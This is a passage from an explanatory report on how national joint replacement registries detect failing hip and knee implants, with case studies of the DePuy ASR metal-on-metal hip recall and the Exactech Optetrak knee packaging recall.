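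A narrower comparison group can also protect an implant from an unfair comparison. Ghadirinejad (2022), in *Statistical approaches to the early assessment of hip and knee replacement prostheses*, separated ordinary knees from the complex designs that surgeons reserve for difficult cases. The ten-year revision rate was 5.2% for ordinary knees and 10.3% for complex ones. With a separate standard for each group, the screen selected more of the ordinary knees and fewer of the complex ones. Ghadirinejad reports that the registry now recommends modern comparison groups of this kind, and the 2023 annual report compares each named hip with other "modern" hips. The registry had already begun to leave discontinued implants out of its comparisons. AOANJRR's *Optetrak PS & Optetrak PS Combination 2021* (2021) notes this change for one knee.

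De Steiger and colleagues suggest that a group of the best-performing implants might be a better standard still, because the average of a whole class partly masks its worst members. Deere, Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) made that kind of comparison with British data in *Assessing the non-inferiority of prosthesis constructs used in hip replacement*. The comparison is useful for a surgeon choosing a hip implant, but less useful for deciding which implants need a warning. In the 2023 Australian report, only 20% of hip combinations with enough data met the benchmark for superior results at ten years, and many of the others had respectable results. The implants with the lowest revision rates have also usually had some luck, so their future results will tend to be a little worse than the standard they set.

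Even a design that a registry has long used as its standard can later become an outlier. Sweden's knee registry used the AGC as its single standard for many years, then switched to a version of the PFC Sigma from the 2014 report. By 2024, the list compiled by Hoogervorst and colleagues included the AGC Anatomic as a Swedish outlier.

### Surgeons and patients as the explanation

A manufacturer whose implant the registry names may object, sometimes rightly, that the surgeons or the patients are to blame. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* (Begun, MacGregor and colleagues, 2020) found that revision rates in the British registry differed between hospitals even after adjustment for patients and implant types. A hospital one standard deviation above the average had a rate about 38% higher. If a few such hospitals favour one implant, that implant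 will look worse than it is.

Begun and colleagues tested whether this could explain their own list of failing hips. They adjusted for age, sex, how surgeons had fixed the implant, and the bearing surface. They also excluded revisions in the first three months, which might reflect surgical technique, and then added a term for each hospital's tendency to revise. Adding the hospital term led to fewer and later alarms, but the same components remained on the list.

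That is good evidence about implants that many hospitals use, but it helps less with rare ones. If a single surgeon has put in all 30 copies of a hip, no statistical model can separate the hip's effect on the results from the surgeon's, and the registry can only wait for other surgeons to use the hip or look for data abroad. This is one reason so many implants are dropped from consideration at the second stage.

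A design may also fail mostly when it is implanted by surgeons who rarely use it. Adjusting for surgeons' experience with the design would be a mistake if the purpose is to advise patients, because ordinary surgeons will operate on them. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, since better training might be enough if the implant is difficult to fit but otherwise sound.

### False alarms

When a registry screens many implants, some sound ones will probably look bad by chance. Suppose 200 hips all fail at exactly the class rate and have 400 component years each. Each has a 2.4% chance of reaching the seven revisions needed to be flagged, so the screen will flag about five of them. A hip with 2,000 component years would need 29 revisions against an expected 14, which has a chance of about 3 in 10,000. False alarms therefore come mainly from rarely used implants. Repeating the screen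 gives these implants more chances to be flagged, although fewer than independent tests would, because each new analysis includes the old data.

The Australian registry does not correct the 0.05 threshold for the number of implants it tests. It relies on the two later stages to remove false alarms. This is reasonable when selection leads only to more analysis, but it would be much less reasonable if the registry published the computer's list without further review.

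Begun and colleagues made the correction statistically instead. Every quarter they tested 236 types of cup and 1,178 combinations of cup and head. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone could produce up to 59 alarms a quarter among the combinations. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks the results from least to most probable and sets the strictest limit for the first. They set the overall level at 0.00625, at which they expected one false alarm roughly every 40 years. With 236 cups, a cup that stood out alone would need a probability below about 0.00003 to raise an alarm.

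The Australian registry's record gives some idea of how often a registry names an implant by mistake. *Joint registry approach for identification of outlier prostheses* (de Steiger, Miller and colleagues, 2013) counts 78 implants or combinations on the registry's list by the 2011 report. Five other conventional hips had been listed but no longer met the criteria after further analysis. One resurfacing hip, a design that caps the ball of the joint instead of replacing it, came off the list and went back on the following year when more data arrived. Every listed total knee implant, and every listed implant for one side of the knee, stayed on.

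Five removals from the list is a low number, but an implant's staying on the list does not independently confirm the original finding, because each year's analysis includes the revisions that led to the naming. Publicity may also make surgeons more willing to operate, as it may have done with the 3M Capital hip, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that naming an implant can affect the results. A registry can also clear an implant too soon, as happened with the resurfacing hip.

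### After an implant is named

De Steiger and colleagues report that surgeons sharply reduced or stopped their use of most implants that national registries named. Some Australian figures fit this pattern. Surgeons used the MiniMax stem 170 times in 2018 and five times in 2022, and the Furlong Evolution stem 75 times in 2021 and four times in 2022. Manufacturers also replace old products, so naming may not fully explain these falls.

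Surgeons have kept using other implants for years after the registry listed them. The registry has named the CPT stem with the Low Profile cup since 2011, yet surgeons used the pair 26 times in 2012 and 31 times in 2019. They used the Taper Fit stem 592 times in 2018 and 834 times in 2022, when it was one of the hips that the registry had "re-identified". Its hazard ratio was close to 1 in the first six months but 2.60 after five and a half years, so a surgeon would be slow to notice the problem in the clinic.

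A registry informs surgeons by naming an implant, but this does not stop them from using it. The three newly named hips still in use in 2023 were the CPT with the G7 cup, the Fixa cup and a stem called the Revision Hip. Two years later, AOANJRR's *Prostheses Investigations* (2025) listed the CPT stem, the Fixa and the Revision Hip among 16 hip implants or combinations that were re-identified and still used.

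### Faster methods

Several newer methods aim to detect failing designs sooner. Begun and colleagues used a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which keeps a running score for each implant. In a standard form designed to detect a revision rate 1.5 times the normal one, each revision adds 0.41 to the score and each expected revision subtracts 0.5, so the score of an implant with an average record tends to fall back to zero. The score never drops below zero, which prevents several good years from hiding a later run of failures. A hip with seven revisions against 2.8 expected would score about 1.4 if its score had never fallen to zero along the way.

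Begun and colleagues ran their method on 251,933 British hip replacements from 2004 to 2012. It gave lasting alarms for three cups, including the ASR resurfacing cup, and they report that it identified the failing components before the registry did. They were working with hindsight, though, and some of the failures were already well known. The statistical safeguards make it unlikely that the alarms were due to chance, but only live use would show how many months earlier the method would detect a failing design.

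*CGR-CUSUM* (2022) reports detection times for hospitals with poor results, not for implants. Among hospitals that a conventional chart had detected within three years, two continuous methods signalled a median of seven and nine months sooner than an older CUSUM. The continuous methods use each failure as soon as it happens, while the older one waits until each patient has completed a fixed period of follow-up.

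Bayesian methods start with an estimate based on similar implants and revise it as evidence arrives. *New Knee Implant Variants Under the Medical Device Regulation* (Paul, 2024) used Australian and Dutch data to estimate the probability that a new knee implant would meet the usual standard, given the features it shared with existing ones. In an invented example, if 80% of knee implants meet the standard, 30% of those have a certain feature, and 36% of all knee implants have it, then the probability that a new implant with the feature meets the standard is 0.80 × 0.30 / 0.36, or 67%.

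This method gives an estimate before the first operation, which counting revisions cannot do. But Paul concluded that it needed to become more reliable and precise before regulators could use it. It also depends on the data including the features that matter. The 3M Capital would probably have scored well because it resembled the Charnley, and its rougher titanium surface might not have been recorded.

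Pooling data across countries is a simpler way to detect a failing design sooner. If four countries each had 100 component years and two revisions for the same hip, none of them would select it under the Australian rule. Together they would have eight revisions against 2.8 expected, and the probability of at least eight occurring by chance would be about 0.008. *Cumulative risk of revision after primary total hip arthroplasty in registries internationally* pooled results for pairs of stems and cups and found that differences appeared mainly from five years onwards. Pooling assumes that registries use the same names for the same parts, which they often do not.

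Part of the delay comes from the reporting schedule rather than the statistics. The 2023 Australian report covered operations up to the end of December 2022, and the surgeons did not meet to review it until August. According to Zhou and colleagues, regulators and manufacturers can see daily figures through secure portals, but the registry publishes its list of named implants only once a year.

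## The ASR hip: from first signal to worldwide withdrawal

The Australian registry named the ASR (articular surface replacement) hip as an outlier in 2007, about four years after the first Australian operations, but surgeons in other countries kept implanting it until 2010. Regulators call a finding like the registry's a safety signal, meaning a pattern in data that suggests a product's balance of benefit and risk is worse than people had thought. The worldwide recall came almost three years after this signal, and by then about 93,000 people had received the device.

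### Metal against metal

In a conventional hip replacement, a metal ball usually turns in a plastic liner, which slowly wears away. Younger and more active patients wear it out soonest. Manufacturers hoped to avoid this by making both surfaces from a cobalt-chromium alloy and so smooth that a film of fluid would keep them apart. Joyce and Langton (2011), in *The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR™) artificial hip joint*, mention claims of a hundredfold reduction in wear. Large metal balls were also expected to dislocate less often, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*, and a resurfacing operation removed less bone.

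DePuy Orthopaedics, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold the ASR in two versions. The resurfacing version put a metal cap over the ball of the patient's own hip joint, while the ASR XL replaced the ball with a large metal one on a stem. Both used the same metal cup, so a fault in the cup would affect both.

The ASR cup was shallow, covering 144 degrees of arc compared with 158 for its main rival, the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing, according to Joyce and Langton. If a surgeon set the cup at a steep angle, the ball pressed on the rim, and the two scraped metal off each other. The metal particles are about a thousand times smaller than plastic ones, so a joint can shed more of them even when it loses less material. The particles and dissolved metal cause inflammation that can destroy the surrounding muscle and bone. Tony Nargol, a surgeon in north-east England, saw this in 2007 when operating on patients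 with groin pain. He told Cohen (2011), whose investigation *Out of joint* appeared in the medical journal BMJ, that the muscles around the hip "were destroyed" and that the pus-like fluid there contained no infection.

The XL could also lose metal where the ball fitted onto the stem. Joyce and Langton describe a woman who had severe tissue damage and needed a revision after 21 months, although her cup was well placed. The connection between ball and stem had lost only 0.7 cubic millimetres of metal.

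Some patients also had very high levels of cobalt and chromium in their blood and reported problems such as failing vision and heart palpitations. Doctors did not know how often the metal caused such illness. In 2011 the registry's director, Stephen Graves, knew of only four published cases worldwide.

### How the ASR reached patients

The ASR entered the European market without a clinical trial. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that it qualified as substantially equivalent to an implant already on sale. DePuy tested it on machines that simulate walking, as European standards required, and the British certification company BSI approved it. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), then accepted the British certificate. The TGA did not have to review the test data itself, according to the health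 department's reply in the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2014).

In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the XL without clinical studies because it was similar to existing hips, but it regarded resurfacing as a new technique and asked for a trial. Cohen reports that after two years the bone under the cap had broken in 4.9% of the ASR patients in that trial, while experienced surgeons should see no more than about 1% a year. The French health agency considered these results in 2008 and refused to fund the device. The FDA turned down the resurfacing version in August 2009, but the XL, which had the same cup, remained on sale in the United States.

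Surgeons had reasons to try the ASR. An early study of the Birmingham hip had recorded one revision among 440 hips over an average of 3.3 years, and the ASR looked like a refinement of the Birmingham. DePuy's sales staff also showed surgeons photographs from a simulator in which the fluid around the Birmingham was black with metal and the fluid around the ASR was clear. Nargol, who had used the Birmingham heavily, switched in 2004 after seeing them. But according to the article the photographs came from, the testers had changed the ASR's fluid, and the two photographs showed different stages of the test. DePuy told Cohen that it would not respond to "speculation".

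Derek McMinn, the surgeon who designed the Birmingham hip, argued publicly in 2005 that the ASR's shallow cup would increase wear. He was right about the cup, but he was defending a rival product and had no revision rates to support his prediction, so surgeons could reasonably have waited for them.

### The signal in Australia

The registry's figures and the responses to them followed this sequence:

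| Date | Registry finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Australia: the resurfacing version has a higher revision rate than the Birmingham, but not significantly | None recorded |
| September–October 2007 | Australia: the resurfacing version is an outlier | Johnson & Johnson agrees to supply only surgeons who take extra training; the TGA informs regulators abroad |
| October 2008 | Australia: the resurfacing version is still an outlier, and so is the XL with one type of stem | The TGA is reviewing its own procedures |
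| October 2009 | Australia: both versions are outliers, the XL with any stem | The TGA expects the company to justify further supply |
| December 2009 | No new report | The company withdraws both versions in Australia |
| April 2010 | England and Wales: the registry reports the ASR to the British regulator | The regulator issues an alert about all metal-on-metal hips |
| August 2010 | England and Wales: new five-year figures | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

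The Australian dates come mainly from a health department timeline that the Parliament of Australia published. Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*, describes the 2006 report as the registry's first published concern. In 2007, the estimated revision rate for the resurfacing version was 5.16% at two years, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.50% to 7.56%. This met the registry's outlier rule, but the wide interval suggests the registry could not have been confident much earlier.

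The XL took longer. The registry knew of its high revision rate by July 2008 and told the TGA that September, but the 2008 report named it only in combination with the Corail stem. Graves told an Australian Senate inquiry that nobody had immediately connected the XL's problems with those of the resurfacing version, although the cups were identical. Combining the two products and analysing every operation that used the cup might have exposed the fault sooner. With the 3M Capital hip, by contrast, an analyst would have needed to separate the variants.

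It took 27 months from the first outlier finding, in September 2007, to withdraw the ASR in Australia and 35 months to withdraw it worldwide. The XL was withdrawn in Australia about 17 months after the registry learned of the problem.

### Why the registries' figures differed

*Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System and the ASR Hip* (2011) compares the ASR operations that the Australian registry had recorded by the end of 2009 with operations using other implants. The table gives the paper's estimates of cumulative percent revision. The last column gives the figures from England and Wales that DePuy cited when it announced the recall, as reported in Healio's *DePuy recalls ASR Hip System due to revision rates* (2010).

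| Version | Australian operations | Revised at five years, Australia | Other implants of the same type, Australia | Revised at five years, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR XL | 4,406 | 9.3% (95% interval 7.3% to 11.9%) | 3.4% | about 13% |
| ASR resurfacing | 1,167 | 10.9% (8.7% to 13.6%) | 4.0% | about 12% |

Both Australian rates were more than two and a half times those of the comparison groups. The XL also did significantly worse than other conventional metal-on-metal hips, so the material alone does not explain its record. Surgeons revised it more often than other conventional hips for loosening, bone loss and reactions to metal.

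The gap between the two countries was modest for the resurfacing version and could be due to chance. Joyce and Langton give a confidence interval of 9.3% to 15.4% for the British figure, which overlaps most of the Australian interval. For the XL, the British figure of 13% is above the Australian interval, but few XL hips had been in place for five years in either country, so both figures were uncertain. The Australian registry's own 2010 annual report had put the XL figure at 7.8%.

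Differences in how readily surgeons operated may also have contributed. Cohen reports that revisions in the British registry rose rapidly after the alert of April 2010. The Australian analysis ended in the month the hip was withdrawn there, so it would have missed most of any similar rise. Some hospitals also checked patients more thoroughly than others. At Nargol's hospital, where doctors tested blood for metal and scanned painful hips, the six-year revision rate was 25% for 418 resurfacings and 49% for 87 XLs. About 10,000 people in the United Kingdom received an ASR, so this group could have raised the national rate by perhaps a percentage point.

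Missing records may help to explain why the British signal came later, but not why the British rate was higher, since unrecorded revisions would make it lower. Britain had almost twice as many ASR patients as Australia, but its registry captured less than half of all operations in 2004. Members of its steering committee, quoted by Wienroth and colleagues, wrote that the registry was not confident of a problem until it had analysed the data for 2008. Its 2009 report gave the ASR resurfacing a three-year revision rate of 7.5%, compared with 3.3% for the Birmingham. The registry said that a more precise method of finding outliers might have drawn attention to the ASR sooner.

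The registries gave different estimates of the size of the problem, but both ranked the ASR far below its rivals. Later figures were much worse than any available at the recall. The Australian revision rate for the XL was already 13.6% at six years, and its hazard ratio after the first eighteen months was 4.92, as Graves reported in 2011. Surgeons eventually revised nearly half of the Australian XLs, though some of those revisions followed the publicity.

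### What the manufacturer argued

DePuy's main argument was that surgeons were placing the cup badly. When the Australian registry first raised its concerns, the company sent surgeons a notice about positioning. It also distributed a paper in which Thomas Vail, one of the ASR's designers, objected that the Australian data did not account for surgeons' learning curve with resurfacing. He pointed out that the Australian revision rate was almost double that of the surgeons who designed the device.

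The cup's position did affect wear, and Australia's expert advisers also thought the operation technically difficult. But Graves told Cohen that surgeons who often implanted the ASR had the same failure rate as those who rarely did, which suggests that inexperience wasn't the main cause. DePuy's own data supported this too. At a conference in 2007, one of its engineers presented results from patients whom the ASR's designers had operated on themselves. Among these patients, 30% of the women and 7.5% of the men had markedly raised levels of metal in their blood, but the engineer still blamed technique. Even if the ASR failed because the cup was slightly misplaced, it also had a design weakness if a rival hip tolerated the same error, and Joyce and Langton's work suggested that the Birmingham did.

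In 2010 the company said that earlier data had shown the ASR performing in line with other large metal-on-metal hips. This argument had some merit for the XL. Large metal-on-metal hips as a group had a five-year revision rate of 7.8% in the 2010 British report, so the XL would have stood out less among them than among all conventional hips. The argument was weaker for the resurfacing version, because the Australian registry had found in 2007 that it was revised at more than twice the rate of other resurfacings.

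DePuy also maintained that it stopped selling the ASR for commercial reasons. In Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System* (2012), DePuy's president, Andrew Ekdahl, wrote that the FDA had asked for significant additional data on the resurfacing version just as demand for resurfacing was falling rapidly. He called withdrawing the American application "purely a business decision". DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide later, after the new British figures, which the company said did not match what it had seen before.

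*Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request* (Meier, 2012) gives a less favourable account, based on the FDA's letter and company records. In the letter, the FDA mostly discussed faults in DePuy's study, but it also called the metal in some patients' blood "concerning" and noted that results abroad were somewhat worse than the company's data indicated. Within weeks, executives planned to end production, sell the remaining stock and move surgeons to other DePuy implants. A senior executive told colleagues in 2009 that the FDA had refused approval because of early revisions in the trial.

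Ekdahl had a point, because refusing a device for lack of adequate data is not the same as finding it unsafe. Sales had also fallen. But British surgeons had been hearing about the ASR's failures at conferences since 2008, and the steering committee members quoted by Wienroth and colleagues thought this almost certainly caused the drop in British sales. If so, the commercial reason was partly a safety reason. Treating it as commercial removed the urgency. The company told Cohen that it ended sales on different dates in different countries because business factors, not safety, had driven the decision.

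### The Australian regulator and the Senate inquiry

A Senate committee examined the Australian response in 2011, and its findings on the ASR are in the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*. The TGA had known since September 2007 that the resurfacing version was an outlier. It met Johnson & Johnson that month, and the company proposed to train surgeons. By May 2008, 15 surgeons had stopped using the implant and 16 had said they would continue. The TGA's group of orthopaedic experts endorsed the training and recommended further monitoring.

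This was a defensible first response if technique was to blame. But a revision often comes years after the original operation, so a single year's figures could not show whether training had worked. Most of the revisions in the 2008 report must have been in patients operated on before the training began. The condition also applied only to the resurfacing version, although about four in five Australian ASR patients received the XL.

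The expert group then did not meet from June 2008 to December 2009. For most of that time the TGA was reviewing whether its procedures were fair to manufacturers. The review concluded that they were, but assessment of flagged implants had stopped in the meantime, and about 30 were awaiting assessment when the group met again. Some members complained that the TGA's actions had been "too weak and too slow". Graves told the committee that the TGA had not always acted quickly enough, but that by 2011 he was satisfied with its approach.

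Rohan Hammett, the TGA's national manager, defended the careful process. The registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates, and only 15 had left the market after review. Hammett argued that automatically removing every flagged device would deprive patients of useful ones. That is a good reason to investigate before withdrawing a product, but it does not explain why the experts did not meet for eighteen months.

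Hammett also credited the TGA's experts with recommending the training in 2007, and said that it had reduced use of the ASR. The records show, however, that the experts did not discuss the ASR at their only meeting that year, and that in May 2008 they endorsed a program the company had already started. *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon* adds, from information supplied by Graves, that use fell most steeply in 2007, before training began in early 2008. Surgeons had apparently responded to the registry's figures, or to what they saw in their own patients, faster than the regulator did.

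The TGA was more effective in October 2009, when it told Johnson & Johnson that the company would have to justify keeping the ASR on sale. Within two months Johnson & Johnson had withdrawn both versions. Xenophon objected that allowing a company to withdraw a product voluntarily lets it avoid the sanction of a forced recall. The department replied that it had removed the ASR ten months before any other country did, but the worldwide recall came eight months after the Australian withdrawal, and Wienroth and colleagues record a withdrawal in New Zealand in 2009 as well. A negotiated withdrawal can be faster than a contested one, so the more serious criticism is that the TGA waited until October 2009 to ask for a justification.

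The committee acknowledged that Australia had acted first but concluded that the response could have been quicker. It criticised the manufacturer more harshly. Asked when it first knew of the high revision rate, Johnson & Johnson cited the non-significant result of 2006 and then the British data of 2010. The committee found it highly unlikely that the company had not known until 2010, because the company had been discussing the problem with the TGA since 2007. The committee was "deeply disturbed" by the apparent delay and said that faster action could have spared many people considerable pain.

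Incident reports were of little help to the TGA. Johnson & Johnson was supposed to report each early revision. By 2011 it had submitted 401 reports about the ASR, only 69 of them before the Australian withdrawal.

Patients often learned of the problem after everyone else. One woman received the resurfacing version in November 2008, more than a year after the registry had alerted the TGA, and connected her illness with the implant only after watching a television programme. A man with an XL learned of the withdrawal from his surgeon six months after it happened.

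### Why sales continued in other countries

In October 2007 the TGA notified foreign regulators of the Australian signal through an established system for exchanging such reports. The notice described Johnson & Johnson's plans for the resurfacing version in Australia, which at that stage were to provide training. A regulator that read it would have learned of a problem that seemed to be one of surgical skill and that the company was already addressing.

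Waiting for local evidence was reasonable at first, because revision rates depend partly on a country's surgeons and patients. Waiting became harder to justify in Britain after the registry's 2009 report. Wienroth and colleagues argue that the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), could have called for a halt to ASR operations based on that report. The MHRA considered the manufacturer responsible for monitoring its devices and acting if they proved unsuitable. It also pointed out that, with its April 2010 alert, it was the first regulator in the world to advise doctors about metal-on-metal hips.

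That month, Nargol and colleagues had told the MHRA that 15% of their ASR patients had needed a revision within five years. According to Nargol, officials believed the findings but said they could not ban the device because the agency would be sued. The MHRA denied that the threat of legal action would ever influence it. Its alert covered metal-on-metal hips in general, and the ASR stayed on sale.

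The FDA had seen foreign results and refused to approve the resurfacing version, but its letter was confidential, so surgeons using the related XL version did not learn of the agency's concerns. DePuy wrote to American surgeons about the cup's failure rate in March 2010, five months before the recall.

The ASR had gone on sale in Australia on the strength of a British certificate, but it stayed on sale in Britain despite the Australian revision figures. Each regulator could act only in its own market, whereas DePuy could have stopped sales everywhere at once. Instead, in November 2009, it announced a phase-out by late 2010, and an official later wrote that the phase-out would end when stocks ran out. Meier reports that nobody knows how many patients received an ASR in the year between the FDA's letter and the recall.

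## What registries detect late or miss

Registries did detect the ASR's failure, but surgeons went on implanting it for almost three more years. One famous case cannot show how many bad implants registries miss, how many good ones they wrongly flag, or whether patients are better off because registries exist.

### What revision leaves out

Registries count revisions because they are hard to dispute. A revision happens on a known day, hospitals everywhere can record it in much the same way, and it is a burden on the patient and the health system. But an implant can fail without being revised. Timothy Wilton, the medical director of the British registry, explained in Healio's *To assist, alert* that some patients with a poor result are too old, frail or ill to have another operation. Their implants look like successes in the registry's figures.

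A revision also depends on a surgeon's decision, as the Capital recall showed. If two designs cause the same amount of pain but one is easier to replace, surgeons will probably revise that one more often. Registries differ in which operations they count as revisions. Hoogervorst and colleagues report that Sweden leaves out revisions for infection, while the British registry includes operations for infection even if the surgeon exchanges no component. A knee implant prone to infection could therefore be an outlier in the British registry but look normal in the Swedish one.

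By the time a registry records a revision, the patient has also already been through the worst of the harm, often for months. *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) used Australian patients' ratings of their own health, on a scale where 1 is full health. Hip patients who needed no revision averaged 0.79. Those about to have a revision averaged 0.35, and they recovered only to 0.64 afterwards.

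Revision rates are still a reasonable way to rank designs used in similar patients, but they are a poor guide to how many patients have a bad result. AI systems have no obvious event like revision to count.

### What other sources find

Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, compared registries with other sources of warning. They randomly selected ten hip stems, ten hip cups and ten knees from a list of 400 hip and knee components in use in Europe. For each, they searched for safety signals published by the end of 2022 in journal articles, the outlier lists of five national registries, regulators' websites in 13 countries, and the manufacturers' websites. They found at least one signal for 21 of the 30 components.

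| Source | Implants with a signal | Implants that no other source flagged | Implants that this source flagged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Journal articles | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety notices from regulators | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Manufacturers' websites | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For eight of the 21 implants, only registries published a signal. But when several sources flagged the same implant, registries were no faster than the others. The 16 manufacturers had published nothing on their websites about any of the 30 implants.

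The sources also reveal different problems. Of the 17 distinct safety notices, eight concerned wrong labels. One hip cup, the RM Pressfit Vitamys, had a notice about packaging that was difficult to open, while registries had flagged the cup only when it was used with one particular cemented stem. Those two signals are probably unrelated. The Vanguard CR knee had a notice about a defective component, and both registries and journal articles recorded a high revision rate, so all three sources probably reflected the same fault.

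Journal articles can identify causes that registries cannot. The Australian registry reported early revisions of the Continuum hip cup, and a Finnish registry study confirmed them. A clinical study then traced the problem to a liner that covered too little of the ball, which made the hip more likely to dislocate.

An earlier study by Hoogervorst and colleagues started from published signals instead of from a sample of implants. They collected 787 safety notices about 38 brands of total knee, and compared these brands with the 35 that registries had named as outliers. Together the two lists covered 47 brands:

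- 26 brands (55%) had safety notices and were also registry outliers;
- 12 (26%) had only safety notices;
- 9 (19%) were only registry outliers.

Neither registry listings nor safety notices consistently came first. The Australian registry listed the Score knee in 2013, six years before its first safety notice. It listed the Attune in 2023, eight years after that knee's first notice. These dates are weak evidence about which source detects problems sooner, because the notice and the listing may concern different faults.

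Knee implants that had only safety notices had a fairly low median revision rate of 2.3% at five years, compared with 6.3% for those that registries had also identified as outliers. Part of this gap exists because registries choose outliers for their high revision rates. Still, the comparison shows that a safety notice alone is a poor guide to whether a knee will need revision.

The 55% overlap probably overstates the agreement, because the comparison matched brands, not variants. For seven of the 26 brands on both lists, the notices did not specify whether the knee was cemented. The notices that did specify this often concerned a different variant from the one the registry had flagged.

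Neither study can show how many signals were false or how many bad implants every source missed, because neither had an independent way to tell which implants were bad. An implant with no signal may be sound, or surgeons may have used it too little for anyone to notice a fault.

The finding that registries listed 18 of 30 randomly chosen implants as unusually bad also needs careful reading. Ten of the twelve registry signals for hips concerned a specific pairing of cup and stem, so the chosen component may not have been at fault. For three of the five knees, Ren and colleagues marked the match as "maybe" because the registry had described the implant too vaguely. With a sample of only 30, the true share of implants with any signal could be from about 50% to 85%. A better test of registries would check how the implants they flag perform in other countries, or in patients who receive them later.

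Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's recall database by hand and found two recalls that their main search had missed. Both were for versions of the Optetrak knee.

### The Exactech knee recall

Exactech, an American manufacturer, introduced the Optetrak knee replacement in 1992. The Australian registry first named it as an outlier in 2007. On 31 August 2021, Exactech began recalling its knee inserts, the plastic bearings between the metal parts, reporting that the bags they came in were defective.

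The inserts reach hospitals in vacuum bags, which should include a layer of ethylene vinyl alcohol (EVOH), a plastic that blocks oxygen. Most of the bags used since 2004 did not have this layer. According to Exactech's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2022), oxygen can then seep into the insert and oxidise its plastic, which loses strength. Once in the knee, the weakened insert can crack, or it can wear faster and shed particles that lead to bone loss. FDA's *Risks with Exactech Joint Replacement Devices with Defective Packaging* (2023) reports that around 80% of Exactech's knee and ankle devices in the United States had the defective packaging.

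Inserts keep oxidizing on the shelf, so two of the same design can carry different risks. In the company's analysis of complaints, the risk of revision for wear was greatest among inserts stored for more than five years. A laboratory test on a fresh insert would probably have missed the fault, but a registry could detect its effects because it counts revisions whatever their cause.

Exactech's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2022), a letter to surgeons, relied heavily on registry figures. In Australia, surgeons had revised 374 of 3,684 Optetrak knees, and hazard ratios for the different combinations ranged from 1.84 to 5.85. In New Zealand, the rate was 1.02 revisions per 100 component years, compared with 0.48 for other knees. In the combination Australian surgeons used most, revisions for loosening, pain and other problems that wear might explain were three to seven times as common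 as in other knees.

These figures could not show that the bags were responsible, because the registries did not record packaging and their results mixed inserts from good and bad bags. The company told surgeons that it was uncertain whether the bags were the only cause. The Optetrak Logic, which replaced the Optetrak from 2011, also came in the faulty bags at times, but according to the company's letter its revision rate at six years was 3.8%, against 3.7% for other manufacturers' knees. That suggests the older design contributed to the failures. But six years may be too short for oxidised plastic to wear through, and the Logic inserts may have spent less time on the shelf. Registries could compare inserts from the two kinds of bag directly if they could match each insert's serial number to the company's packing records.

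Pijls (2023), in *The value of hip and knee arthroplasty registries*, credits the registries with helping to uncover the packaging fault. Pijls, who holds a paid post at the Dutch registry, cites a revision rate of 14% at ten years for the recalled knee, where about 5% would be normal. Such figures plausibly prompted the company to look for a cause, but Pijls does not trace how that happened. The recall came 14 years after the first Australian listing. Surgeons who saw the listing had good reason to choose another knee, even without knowing about the packaging fault.

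Finding the cause helped patients with other implants, because Exactech also recalled the ankles and hips it had packed in the same type of bag. But as with the ASR, patients in some countries were protected later than those in others. In February 2022, the company extended its American recall to every knee and ankle in a defective bag. It sent notices to Dutch and Swiss distributors in July and August, and acknowledged that surgeons had implanted affected devices in the meantime. In December 2024, according to an FDA recall entry, Exactech recalled some hip liners that it had again packed without the layer.

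### Catching failures earlier

A registry can detect a bad design only after many patients have received it. More than a million people had metal-on-metal hips before concerns about them spread internationally, according to Ren and colleagues. *The role of national registries in improving patient safety* attributes the delay partly to registries' focus on revision, the lack of real-time monitoring, and the absence of an agreed standard for acceptable safety. Publication rules add to the delay, because the British registry requires 2,500 procedures before it reports a particular implant's revision rate, and the Australian registry requires 500.

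But a few hundred patients are sometimes enough for a registry to detect a bad design. Two hundred people followed for two years provide 400 component years, and with that much exposure the Australian screen selected the hip in the earlier example at seven revisions. A hip that fails at three times the class rate of 0.7 revisions per 100 component years would have 8.4 expected revisions and about a 73% chance of reaching seven. The harm from a design that fails early and badly therefore depends mostly on how many people receive it during those two years.

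Because registries can be slow to detect a bad implant, some new implants are introduced under supervision. In Beyond Compliance, a British scheme, a manufacturer releases a new implant gradually while independent experts review the results, including those in the national registry. If the implant is bad, hundreds of patients receive it instead of tens of thousands. The scheme can do little about designs that fail only after eight or ten years, unless surgeons are willing to wait that long. It is also voluntary, so a manufacturer with doubts about a product can stay out.

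Another response is to steer surgeons towards implants with a long record. The Orthopaedic Data Evaluation Panel (ODEP), also British, rates each implant on the number of years of evidence and the strength of that evidence, so hospitals can see which hips have performed well for ten years. *Validating Orthopaedic Data Evaluation Panel (ODEP) Ratings Across 9 Orthopaedic Registries* (Hoogervorst, van Tilburg and colleagues, 2024) found that rated hips performed better than unrated ones. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the panel awards ratings for low revision rates. Ratings also don't help the first patients to receive a new implant, whose outcomes supply the evidence for its later rating.

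The standard also has to be demanding enough. A Dutch scheme from 2013 classed a hip implant as well performing if surgeons had revised no more than 5% of them within five years. The average five-year revision rate for Dutch hips was then about 2.7%, so an implant that failed almost twice as often as average could still pass.

Researchers can also look for signs that an implant may fail before it does. In radiostereometric analysis (RSA), the surgeon places tiny metal beads in the bone, and paired X-rays are then used to measure the implant's movement to within a fraction of a millimetre. An implant that keeps moving in the first two years is more likely to work loose later. *New Horizons of Cementless Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a review, cites a finding that each millimetre of movement is associated with an 8% increase in the five-year revision rate. An RSA study needs only a few dozen patients.

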